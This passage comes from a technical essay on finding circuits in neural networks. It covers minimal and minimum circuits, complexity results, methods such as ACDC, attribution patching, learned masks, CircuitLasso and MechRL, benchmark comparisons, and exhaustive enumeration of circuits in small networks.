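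A looser test can help, but whether it does can depend on the order of deletion. Suppose the circuit's output may differ from the network's by up to 1. Greedy deletion in the order A, B, C then removes A and B and correctly keeps C. In the order B, C, A, it removes B, which makes the output 3, then removes C, which makes the output 1, and keeps only A. Both circuits pass the looser test, even though B cancels A's entire contribution to the full network's output.

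### Minimum, minimal and quasi-minimal circuits

The failure depends on what "smallest" means. A circuit is minimum if no passing circuit is smaller. A minimal circuit contains no smaller passing circuit, though a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the network. A quasi-minimal circuit contains at least one component known to be necessary, but may also contain any number of unnecessary ones. Hadad and colleagues add locally minimal circuits, which fall between minimal and quasi-minimal. Removing any single component makes such a circuit fail, but removing several at once may not. In the example above, C is a minimum circuit, while A, B and C together are only locally minimal.

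They use a toy network to show that the grades differ. It has two binary inputs, x and y, and six components, and it outputs 1 if an odd number of components are on. Component 1 copies y, components 2 and 3 copy x, components 4 and 5 are on when x and y differ, and component 6 is always off. The two pairs of duplicates cancel, so the network always outputs y.

| Circuit | Strongest grade it meets | Reason |
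|---|---|---|
| All six | Quasi-minimal | It can't lose component 1, but can lose component 6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Locally minimal | It can't lose any one component, but can lose 2 and 3 together |
| 2 and 4 | Minimal | Neither works alone |
| 1 | Minimum | No smaller circuit works |

The last two circuits share no components, yet both match the network on every input. Component 1 scores higher only under an objective that rewards circuits with fewer components.

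Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find by binary search. The researcher fixes an order in which to remove the components, one after another. The full network passes and the empty one fails, so at some point removing a component must turn a passing circuit into a failing one. To find such a point, the researcher tests the circuit halfway through the order, keeps the half that has a pass at one end and a failure at the other, and repeats. For 32,000 edges, this takes 15 tests. The search returns a passing circuit with one component whose removal makes it fail, but the other components may be unnecessary. On C + A − B, if A is removed first, the search returns all three components.

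Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this explains why circuit discovery has had mixed results. A polynomial-time method such as ACDC is unlikely to solve the hard problems but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which share some useful properties with better ones. They leave open whether a fast algorithm can always find a minimal circuit when there is no limit on its size.

Greedy deletion finds a minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. If a circuit fails without a component, every smaller circuit inside it also fails without that component, so a decision to keep a component stays correct as others are deleted. The test for C + A − B isn't monotonic, because C passes alone but fails when A is added, which makes the output 3.

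Hadad and colleagues describe a class of tests that are monotonic by construction. Roughly, the circuit must match the network even when the components outside it take any combination of values they could have on a range of inputs. Adding a component then only replaces a range of possible values with the correct one. Suppose A and B in the example could each independently take any value from 0 to 1. C alone would no longer pass, because the output could be anything from 1 to 3. All three components would be necessary, so greedy deletion would be right to keep them, and the unchanged algorithm would meet the new objective.

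### The precedent of actual causation

Researchers had already faced this combination of a complete model, a hard search and a disputed definition in studying actual causation, the question of what caused a particular event. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that can handle overdetermination, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks. Roughly, something is a cause if the event depends on it when certain other variables are held at suitable values, with further conditions to ensure that those values aren't themselves responsible for the event. If Billy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters only if Suzy does, so Suzy's throw is a cause. By the same reasoning, Billy's throw is also a cause.

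The definition also counts component x as a cause in McGrath and colleagues' toy model, where a backup takes over only when x changes. If the backup stays at its actual value of zero, the output depends on x.

The hard part is finding which variables to hold fixed, and at what values. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2013), in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, point out that the result of any single intervention can be computed in polynomial time, but that deciding what is a cause is intractable in general. They had established this in earlier work, including *Complexity Results for Structure-Based Causality* (2002). The problem is NP-complete if every variable has two possible values, and Σ2p-complete otherwise. They found that polynomial time is enough if the causal graph is a tree and there are limits on how many values each variable can take and how many direct causes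 it can have, but a transformer's graph is far from a tree.

Suppose one person loads a second person's gun, but the second person never shoots. A third person loads and fires their own gun, and a prisoner dies. Halpern and Pearl's original definition counts loading the unused gun as a cause of the death. They later revised the definition because of cases like this, and the new version no longer counts it. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) shows that the revision also moves the problem of deciding whether something is a cause into a different complexity class, one that combines a Σ2p problem with the complement of another.

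They also discuss a graded measure, the degree of responsibility. If at least k other things must change before an event depends on a given cause, that cause has responsibility 1/(k + 1). A voter on the winning side of a 6–5 vote has responsibility 1, while each voter in an 11–0 vote has responsibility 1/6, because five others would have to switch first. In A OR B with both components on, each component has responsibility 1/2, even though ablating either one alone has no effect.

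This precedent supports the search view more directly than the theorems about neural networks do. In these examples, people know the causal model fully, but they still have to decide what should count as a cause and then find what meets that definition. These two tasks correspond closely to choosing an objective and searching for a circuit.

### Circuits with proofs

Sampling a few inputs can't establish that a circuit works on all the inputs nearby. Hadad and colleagues address this with neural network verifiers, programs that can prove that a network's output stays within given limits across a region of inputs. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use the verifier to check whether any input in the region makes their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. Greedy deletion then removes a component only if the verifier can prove that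 the smaller circuit stays within that tolerance across the region.

They tried this on four small vision networks, using groups of three images and setting ablated components to zero. For handwritten digits, for instance, the circuit's logit for the correct digit had to stay within 2 of the full network's on every image whose pixel values differed from one of the originals by at most 0.01. They compared the results with ordinary greedy deletion, which tested only the three images themselves:

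| Network | Components | Ordinary circuit: average size | Ordinary circuits that hold across the region | Certified circuit: average size | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

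Every certified circuit necessarily holds across its region because the verifier approved each deletion. The ordinary circuits' failures are more informative. They were frequent even though the permitted changes to the images were tiny and the certified circuits needed only one to three more components on average. Ordinary greedy deletion took less than half a second.

The guarantee requires larger circuits as the region grows. When the digit images could vary by 0.05 per pixel instead of 0.01, none of the ordinary circuits met the guarantee, and the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons. A circuit that includes almost the whole network explains very little, even if it is certified.

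Hadad and colleagues ran a second certification, which required the circuit to match the network on the original images while the components outside it took the values they would have on any input in a region. Circuits found by ablating with zero or average values passed between 33% and 63% of the time, depending on the network. The certified circuits were of similar size, and on the digit network they averaged 17 neurons, compared with 20 for those found with zeros.

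Hadad and colleagues also looked for minimum circuits, using a test designed to be monotonic. Under such a test, if removing some set of components breaks the full network, every passing circuit must contain at least one member of that set. The smallest selection of components with a member from every such set is therefore a minimum circuit. Finding that selection is another NP-complete problem, but existing solvers often handle it well. If only some of the sets are known, the smallest selection that covers them still gives a lower bound on the size of any passing circuit. On the digit network, they collected sets of up to three neurons, and some of the circuits from greedy deletion matched the bound, which proves that no smaller circuit would have passed.

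The largest of the four networks has 72 components, compared with more than 32,000 edges for the language model GPT-2 Small. Verification is also NP-hard, and even on these networks the verifier ran out of time on a small share of the robustness checks. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to scale further as verifiers improve, but acknowledge that transformers remain a major challenge.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the circuit won't change if someone makes a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find it. The method, randomized smoothing, repeats the discovery on many versions of the dataset with examples randomly deleted, and abstains on components whose results are too close to call. This addresses the instability of circuits between samples, but it doesn't show that the circuit is the smallest one or that a different discovery method would find the same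 one.

### Do worst-case results describe trained networks?

NP-completeness concerns the hardest instances of a problem, and trained networks may not be among them. The network of acquaintances was constructed to prove a theorem and has no practical use. GPT-2 Small is also a single network of fixed size, so a theorem about how difficulty grows with size doesn't directly show how hard its circuits are to find.

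Adolfi and colleagues reply that researchers know so little about the problems of interpretability that worst-case analysis is a sensible place to start, because it shows which problems they can solve without extra assumptions. They accept that training might give networks a "benevolent" structure that lets general heuristics succeed, but argue that the experimental evidence is against this, since existing methods often give conflicting results and often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. They also cite theoretical limits on how often a fast heuristic can give the right answer to an intractable problem.

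Neither part of the reply is conclusive. The theoretical limits concern errors over all possible instances, and trained networks may be a small and unusual fraction of these. A method can also return a poor circuit because the problem is hard, because the method is bad, or because the objective was too loose to distinguish that circuit from a better one. Disagreement between methods doesn't show which of these is the cause.

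There is good evidence that a model's structure can make such problems easy. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied explanations in terms of inputs, such as the smallest change to a rejected application that would get it accepted. Finding that change is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons but takes only polynomial time for a perceptron with no hidden layers. Both models are fully known, so the difference comes from their structure. Simas could check the digit classifier against all 4.3 billion inputs without running each one because the classifier was a decision tree, whose branches divide the inputs into few enough groups to check.

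The digit circuits that matched their lower bound suggest that the smallest circuits can sometimes be easy to find in trained networks too, though this evidence comes from 31 neurons and an unusually strict test. If P ≠ NP, any fast method that reliably finds the smallest circuits in trained networks must use some property that networks in general lack. Adolfi and colleagues recommend identifying any such property so that researchers can design algorithms around it and prove when they will work.

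## Tests of search algorithms on networks with known circuits

If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm finds the smallest circuit in every network, but one might still do well on the networks people study. To test this, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know, so they can compare it with the algorithm's output. They also need to measure how much compute the search uses, because one intervention takes little compute but a search may need tens of thousands of them.

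### Where the known circuits come from

The strictest way to test a search algorithm is to write the circuit first and build the network from it. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr turns a RASP program into a transformer's weights. One program reverses a list, so that 0, 3, 2, 1 becomes 1, 2, 3, 0. Another computes, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The compiler assigns each step of the program to particular components, so we know which ones the computation uses.

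Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, and an algorithm might succeed on them for that reason alone. InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers, is meant to be more realistic. Each transformer was trained to match a compiled one, including when internal values from one input's run were copied into another's. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that this training also penalises any contribution to the output from components outside the circuit. The resulting weights resemble those of an ordinary network, but the circuit is still known.

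A weaker standard is a circuit that people have mapped by hand in an ordinary language model. The most studied example is GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The hand-mapped circuit has 1,041 edges. Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits like this probably include unnecessary edges and leave out important ones. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

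### ACDC

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, dates from 2023, and later papers still use it as a baseline. Conmy and colleagues began by describing how researchers had been finding circuits by hand:

1. They chose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it, and a score for how well the model performs it.
2. They chose a level of detail, which turns the model into a graph.
3. They patched components and edges repeatedly, removing as many as they could without losing the behaviour.

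ACDC automates only the third step. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the value each edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, and runs the model. If the output barely changes, ACDC permanently removes the edge. Once a component no longer feeds anything in the circuit, ACDC doesn't need to test the edges leading into it.

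To decide whether the output has changed, ACDC uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities p and the circuit's probabilities q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens and the circuit assigns them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.037. ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the average divergence by less than a threshold, τ, so a higher threshold usually gives a smaller circuit.

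This rule limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. The divergence starts at zero and can rise by almost τ with each edge removed, so 30,000 removals at τ = 0.001 could in principle raise it to nearly 30. Researchers therefore still have to check the finished circuit as a whole.

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. All 68 were among the 262 edges of the hand-mapped circuit, and they covered all five component types that earlier researchers had described. ACDC left out about three quarters of the hand-mapped circuit, but the comparison can't show whether those edges were unnecessary or ACDC missed them.

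Conmy and colleagues also compared algorithms across many thresholds using AUROC, which can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the known circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score 0.5. ACDC scored 0.87 on IOI, 0.85 on Greater-Than and 0.98 on completing Python documentation. The best alternative they tried scored 0.82, 0.81 and 0.94.

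These scores depended heavily on how they corrupted the edges. When they replaced values with zeros instead of values from another prompt, ACDC's score fell to 0.54 on IOI and 0.70 on Greater-Than. On the two Tracr programs, the effect was reversed. With zeros, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any positive threshold. With values from other inputs, it scored 0.68 on the program that computes fractions and 0.20 on the one that reverses lists, which is far worse than guessing. This can happen when an edge carries the same value on every input, such as a token's position. Swapping values between inputs leaves that edge unchanged, so it looks unnecessary, while setting it to zero breaks the program.

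By default, ACDC tests edges from later components before those from earlier ones. Conmy and colleagues report that the order of testing changed the result on one task, continuing a repeated phrase. They also found that ACDC tends to miss components that lower the score of the right answer. On IOI, it recovered them only at very low thresholds.

### Estimating effects with gradients

ACDC needs thousands of runs for each behaviour. Most later methods save time by estimating the effects of interventions instead of carrying them out.

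Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, uses the gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes as an activation changes. Suppose a component has activation a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, and the score is m. The true effect of patching in a′ is m(a′) − m(a). Attribution patching approximates this as

(a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a,

with the gradient taken on the clean run. In other words, it assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from a to a′.

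One backward pass computes the gradient for every component at once, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every component's effect for a given prompt. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, applies the same formula to edges. Because each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, EAP multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at the other's input. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so EAP takes the equivalent of roughly four forward passes per prompt, compared with more than 32,000 to patch every edge of GPT-2 Small separately.

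The approximation fails when the score doesn't change at a steady rate. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as the activation a goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the gradient at a = 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. A similar problem occurs when an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token.

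EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. In the example, five evenly spaced points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated drop is 0.6. With 50 points, the estimate is 0.96. EAP-IG usually uses five points, so it takes several times as much compute as EAP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead changes the rules for computing gradients and reports that this works well for edges in the language model Llama 3.1.

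Averaging doesn't help when edges interact. Suppose a component multiplies two inputs that are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching either input lowers the output by 1, and so does patching both, but adding the separate effects would predict a drop of 2. For small changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ along two edges into the same component, Tan and colleagues derive the correction Δ₁ᵀQΔ₂, where Q contains the second derivatives of the score. Methods that score each edge separately, including exact patching of one edge at a time, leave this term out.

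### Learning which edges to keep

Learned masks take interactions into account by changing many edges at once. Each edge has an adjustable number α between 0 and 1, and carries

α × clean value + (1 − α) × corrupted value.

Gradient descent, the method used to train networks, then adjusts all these numbers together to make as many of them as possible small while keeping the model's output the same. At the end, researchers round each number to 0 or 1. In 2024, Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Edge Pruning, which does this for the edges of a transformer, and applied it to a language model with 13 billion parameters.

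Learning a mask requires running the model forwards and backwards at every training step, the result can depend on where training starts, and each circuit size normally needs a separate training run. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) avoid the separate runs by choosing a circuit size at random for each step. One training run then ranks all the components, and the top of the ranking gives a circuit of any desired size. They prove that, on average, a single step of basic gradient descent from their starting point gives the same scores as a version of integrated gradients that weights some points more than others. On this account, the gradient estimates are the first step of a search that mask learning continues.

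In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) search over sets of attention heads with JuntaLearner, which patches large sets first and then gradually smaller ones, favouring heads that belong to sets with large effects. It can also hold some later heads at their clean values so that they can't compensate for the patched ones. In the IOI circuit, the main heads that copy the name to the output have a misleadingly small effect of 0.14 when patched as a group, compared with 0.74 for their backups, because the backups compensate. When compensation is partly blocked, the order reverses, with the main heads scoring 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

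### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced *MIB*, a public benchmark for comparing these methods. It covers four tasks, including IOI and arithmetic, in four language models. These models have no known circuits, so the benchmark measures how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's preference for the right answer. One of its two scores, CMD, is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and the full model's, so lower is better. They also trained a separate transformer to contain a known IOI circuit, for which they report AUROC.

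These are some of their IOI results:

| Method | Model runs needed | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 Small (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Llama-3.1 8B (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | None | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | One per edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too expensive |
| EAP | A few | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | Several | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
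| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | Several per layer | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | A training run | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Too expensive |

Exact patching finds the best circuits for GPT-2 Small but, surprisingly, does worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: limited compute forced them to use fewer examples with it, and it measures each edge separately. The second is a reason to doubt that reducing the compute each intervention takes would be enough to solve the problem. The learned mask, which considers many edges at once, wasn't the best either. The smaller differences in the AUROC column may not mean much, since they come from a single network and even the random rankings, averaged over three attempts, scored 0.44 instead of 0.5.

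Researchers have since improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that drew eight new methods from three teams. Combining the scores of several methods worked particularly well, as did discarding edges that seemed to help on some samples of prompts and hurt on others.

Matryoshka attribution then took first place on MIB's leaderboard in 2026, averaging 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95 on CPR, the benchmark's other score. CPR is the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, so circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favor the right answer far more strongly than the model does, which can happen if they leave out the components that suppress that answer.

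CPR also gives little weight to small circuits. Half of the score comes from circuits containing more than half of the network, and less than 1% comes from circuits containing under 1% of it. Arora and colleagues point out both flaws themselves. On a measure that gives more weight to small circuits and depends only on whether they still favour the right answer, their method is sometimes ahead of integrated gradients and sometimes slightly behind. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat the published Matryoshka circuits on CMD, which penalises overshooting.

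It is therefore hard to name a single best algorithm. The methods have become much better at what they optimise, and the circuits EAP-IG finds come close to the full model's behaviour on several tasks, with very little computation. But most of this progress is on tests of whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, not on tests of whether a method recovers a known circuit.

### A policy that learns to search

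All of these methods start again for each new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) asked whether a network could learn a search procedure and reuse it. Khadka trained a policy on 12 behaviours of GPT-2 Small using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. At each step, the policy removes up to 30 edges, removes every edge leaving one component, or stops. It gains reward for making the circuit smaller and loses reward if faithfulness falls below a target.

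The policy doesn't search the whole graph. EAP-IG first picks the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, and the policy chooses among those. Khadka compared it with ACDC and EAP-IG by looking for the smallest circuit from each with a faithfulness of at least 0.9:

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | ACDC: runs | EAP-IG: edges | Policy: edges | Policy: runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
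| Greater-Than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Python documentation | 502 | 19,940 | 2,000 | 725 | 2,448 |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 4,155 | 100 | 390 | 2,422 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | None up to 3,000 | 290 | 2,446 |
| Capitals of countries | None | 5,171 | 3,000 | 650 | 2,364 |

The policy's circuits for Python documentation and capitals reached 0.89, just short of the target. Khadka scored the edges for EAP-IG in two ways, and the table gives the smaller circuit that reached the target. Once the edges have scores, choosing a circuit takes no further runs.

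ACDC found a smaller circuit than the policy on nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka tested. Its one failure was on capitals, where its best circuit reached only 0.72. EAP-IG did well when a behaviour depended on a few edges, but it needed thousands of edges when the behaviour was more spread out. Running more interventions therefore still produces smaller circuits, three years after ACDC appeared.

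Khadka doesn't claim that the policy saves computation. Training took about 600,000 runs. The policy saves roughly 5,800 runs per behaviour compared with ACDC, so it would have to handle about 100 behaviours to offset its training. For behaviours outside the training set, the circuits in the table also needed about 40,000 extra training runs each, which is more than the policy saves.

Some of the trained policy's skill carried over to seven new behaviours. It found circuits for these without further training, with faithfulness between 0.83 and nearly 1. EAP-IG ranked between 30% and 50% of the edges in the policy's circuits too low to include in a circuit of the same size, and deleting those edges reduced faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours. The circuits also contained most or all of the components that people had identified by hand. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because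 a circuit with several hundred edges can easily include most of GPT-2 Small's 156 heads and MLPs.

### Going back to observation

ACDC, like constraint-based causal discovery, tests each edge separately. To avoid this, CircuitLasso, the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, infers the circuit from recorded activations, without intervening on the network's components.

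The method runs the model on clean and corrupted prompts and records what each component does. It then predicts each component's activation as a weighted sum of the activations of earlier components. If the columns of X are the recorded activations for each prompt and A holds the weights, it minimises

‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

The first term measures the prediction error. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This technique is called the lasso. The nonzero weights are the edges of the circuit. CircuitLasso allows only earlier components to predict later ones, so it never has to infer the direction of an edge.

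The paper's motive is to reduce computing time. It studies sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small, with 32,768 features per layer, which gives about a billion possible edges between each pair of neighbouring layers. Testing these edges one at a time, at a thousand runs per second, would take 12 days for each pair.

The researchers tested CircuitLasso on 16 small InterpBench transformers and one that performs IOI. They counted how many edges each method wrongly added or missed:

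| Method | Mean errors, all 17 networks | Mean time | Share of known edges found, 16 small networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds | 40% |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds | 49% |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds | 30% |

A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso made slightly fewer errors, 2.84 on average, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

CircuitLasso came close to EAP-IG in a third of the time, and the two made the same number of errors on 11 of the 16 small networks. But neither did very well. The known circuits in these networks have only two to eight edges, so an algorithm that returned no edges would average 3.3 errors. CircuitLasso averaged about 2.3, EAP-IG 2.2 and EAP 3.1, and none of the methods recovered any of the 16 circuits exactly.

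CircuitLasso might seem to count against the claim that identification is no longer a problem, since it returns to the kind of data that makes identification difficult. The paper states that "we do not appeal to identifiability theorems". Those theorems require the analysis to include every common cause and to assume the right form of equation and noise. The paper acknowledges that these conditions hold only approximately in a transformer, where the "noise" is the error from treating a nonlinear system as linear.

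Suppose Y copies X exactly and Z copies Y exactly. Then X, Y, and any mixture of the two whose weights add up to 1 predict Z equally well. These options have the same error and the same penalty, so the lasso cannot distinguish between them, and more prompts won't help. Observation alone therefore cannot identify the circuit, but changing Y while leaving X alone would show in one run that Z copies Y.

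The paper's example circuit from GPT-2 Small probably contains an error of this kind. It links a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self". The researchers call this link spurious and suggest that the two kinds of word often occur together in the data. Observational data alone might not settle the question, but anyone can overwrite the first feature and see whether the second changes.

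CircuitLasso therefore fits the search view better than it first appears to. It avoids interventions because a billion of them would take too long, and this leaves some ambiguity in its results. A researcher could use the lasso to shortlist edges and then test only those by intervention. The claim about free interventions does need a qualification, though. Each intervention takes almost no time, but a researcher who can't run enough of them faces some of the same ambiguities as one who can't intervene at all.

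### What a planted circuit can test

Known circuits are most useful for exposing an algorithm's failures. If an algorithm misses half the edges in a circuit that someone deliberately built, researchers can't attribute the failure to a mistake in a manually identified circuit. They also know that the network contains a circuit of the right size, so a bad result points to the search or to a mismatch between the circuit and the test used to find it. ACDC's results on the Tracr programs show such a mismatch, because ACDC succeeded with one kind of ablation and failed with another on the same network.

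An algorithm can score well for ranking edges and still return a poor circuit, because it also has to choose how many edges to keep. Suppose a graph has 100 edges, two of them in the circuit, and an algorithm ranks those two first and sixth. Its AUROC is 0.98, but a circuit made of its top two edges would be half wrong.

Success is harder to interpret, partly because the test networks are small and alike. Tan and colleagues set aside 48 of the InterpBench networks because each had the same circuit as one of eight others. Making more is difficult, and when they tried to produce networks from 30 further programs, 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour. The largest network in their final test has 1,520 edges, less than a twentieth of the number in GPT-2 Small.

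Tan and colleagues also trained a graph neural network on 25 networks with known circuits. Its median AUROC on 16 others was 0.946. It may have learned something general about circuits, or only the traces left by this method of planting them. The researchers limit their conclusions to networks of this kind.

Planting a circuit also removes much of the difficulty found in ordinary models. InterpBench's training discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the output, so backup components like those in GPT-2 Small are unlikely. An algorithm that ranks edges one at a time could do well on such a network but fail on one with many overlapping mechanisms.

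Even a perfectly planted circuit may not be the only one that works. In a six-component network that Hadad and colleagues built, component 1 reproduces the output by itself, and so do components 2 and 4 together. If someone had planted component 1 and an algorithm returned 2 and 4, the algorithm would score zero against the known circuit, even though the circuit it found matches the network's output on every input.

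## Exhaustive enumeration of circuits

Ties like this also occur in networks not designed to have them. Researchers can find them all by testing every possible circuit in a small enough network, or every subset of a small enough group of neurons. This removes the search problem, so any remaining ambiguity must have another cause.

### Four searches in one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small multilayer perceptrons to act as logic gates. One network learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They describe four searches for explaining such a network:

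1. **Circuits.** They ran every possible subgraph as a network on its own, with everything else deleted, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. There were 85.
2. **Interpretations.** For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate. A reading splits a neuron's activations into "off" and "on", and it is valid if the result always matches some gate applied to the neurons that feed into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.
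3. **Algorithms.** They listed the formulas made of AND, OR and NOT that compute XOR. There are 56 with no more than three levels of nesting. For this network, they picked two candidates by hand.
4. **Mappings.** They looked for neurons that could stand for a formula's intermediate steps. To test a mapping, they copied the chosen neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked that the output changed as the formula predicts. They found 159 mappings that passed for every pair of inputs, even after leaving out any that a broader mapping already covered. Both formulas had some.

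Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. By that standard, most of the explanations of this network are incompatible.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks with no valid explanation. The interpretation counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

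The number of circuits fell as a network had to learn more gates at once, up to about four. Méloux and colleagues had expected this because a network with more to do has fewer spare neurons. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they may have less spare capacity than a toy network with one task, but nobody can count their circuits to check.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They enumerated circuits only in its last few layers, which were about the size of the XOR network, and found 3,209 valid ones. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the whole network would have at least 3,209. This extends the result to realistic data, but the part they could enumerate was still tiny.

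### Where the numbers come from

The test for a perfect circuit had no size limit, so a circuit and a larger one containing it can both pass. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations they found for one circuit in a second XOR network, and many of these conflict less than one might expect from the total.

This circuit has two neurons in its first hidden layer. The cut-offs in the list imply that each neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are off, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are on. The search allowed only "off" and "on", so it had to divide these three levels into two. If the dividing line falls between the lower two levels, the neuron is a NAND gate, which is on unless both inputs are on. If it falls between the upper two, the neuron is a NOR gate, which is on only if both inputs are off. Both readings are correct but incomplete. A reading with three levels,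 in which the activation indicates how many inputs are on, would include both.

Other interpretations differ only over situations that never arise. The 24 interpretations use six sets of cut-offs, and within each set only the names of the gates change. For example, one neuron in the second layer receives a NAND and a NOR, and it could be an OR gate or a copy of the NAND. These two descriptions disagree only when the NAND is off and the NOR is on, which would require both of the network's inputs to be on and off at once. But a researcher could create that combination by overwriting the two neurons, and see which description fits.

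The mappings contain similar duplicates. Four of the 56 formulas fitted this second network, with a total of 12 mappings. Two of the four amount to "at least one input, but not both" and "not (both or neither)". They use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron's high value stands for a statement or its negation. The other two formulas form a similar pair with a redundant extra step. Merging each pair leaves six mappings.

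So the totals overstate how much the explanations conflict, but removing the duplicates still leaves 59 perfect circuits in the second network, and either of two neurons can represent "at least one input is on".

### The Lion King neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, extended exhaustive testing to language models by limiting it to 12 neurons at a time. Yavuz was responding to a demonstration in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire in which Cammarata argues that people can understand most individual neurons.

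In the demonstration, as Yavuz describes it, the language model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. Removing 18 neurons related to the film changed the answer to "Simba" and lowered the probability of "Scar" to 24%. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 91%. The 18 film-related neurons clearly matter, but the demonstration doesn't show whether all of them are necessary or whether removing other neurons would have had the same effect.

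Yavuz didn't test those 18 neurons, but ran a similar experiment on three smaller models, using 20 two-step questions. One was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question that a model could answer, Yavuz selected 12 influential MLP neurons and overwrote them with their values from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counts as flipped if the model then gives "Simba" a higher logit than "Scar". Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of each group:

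| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
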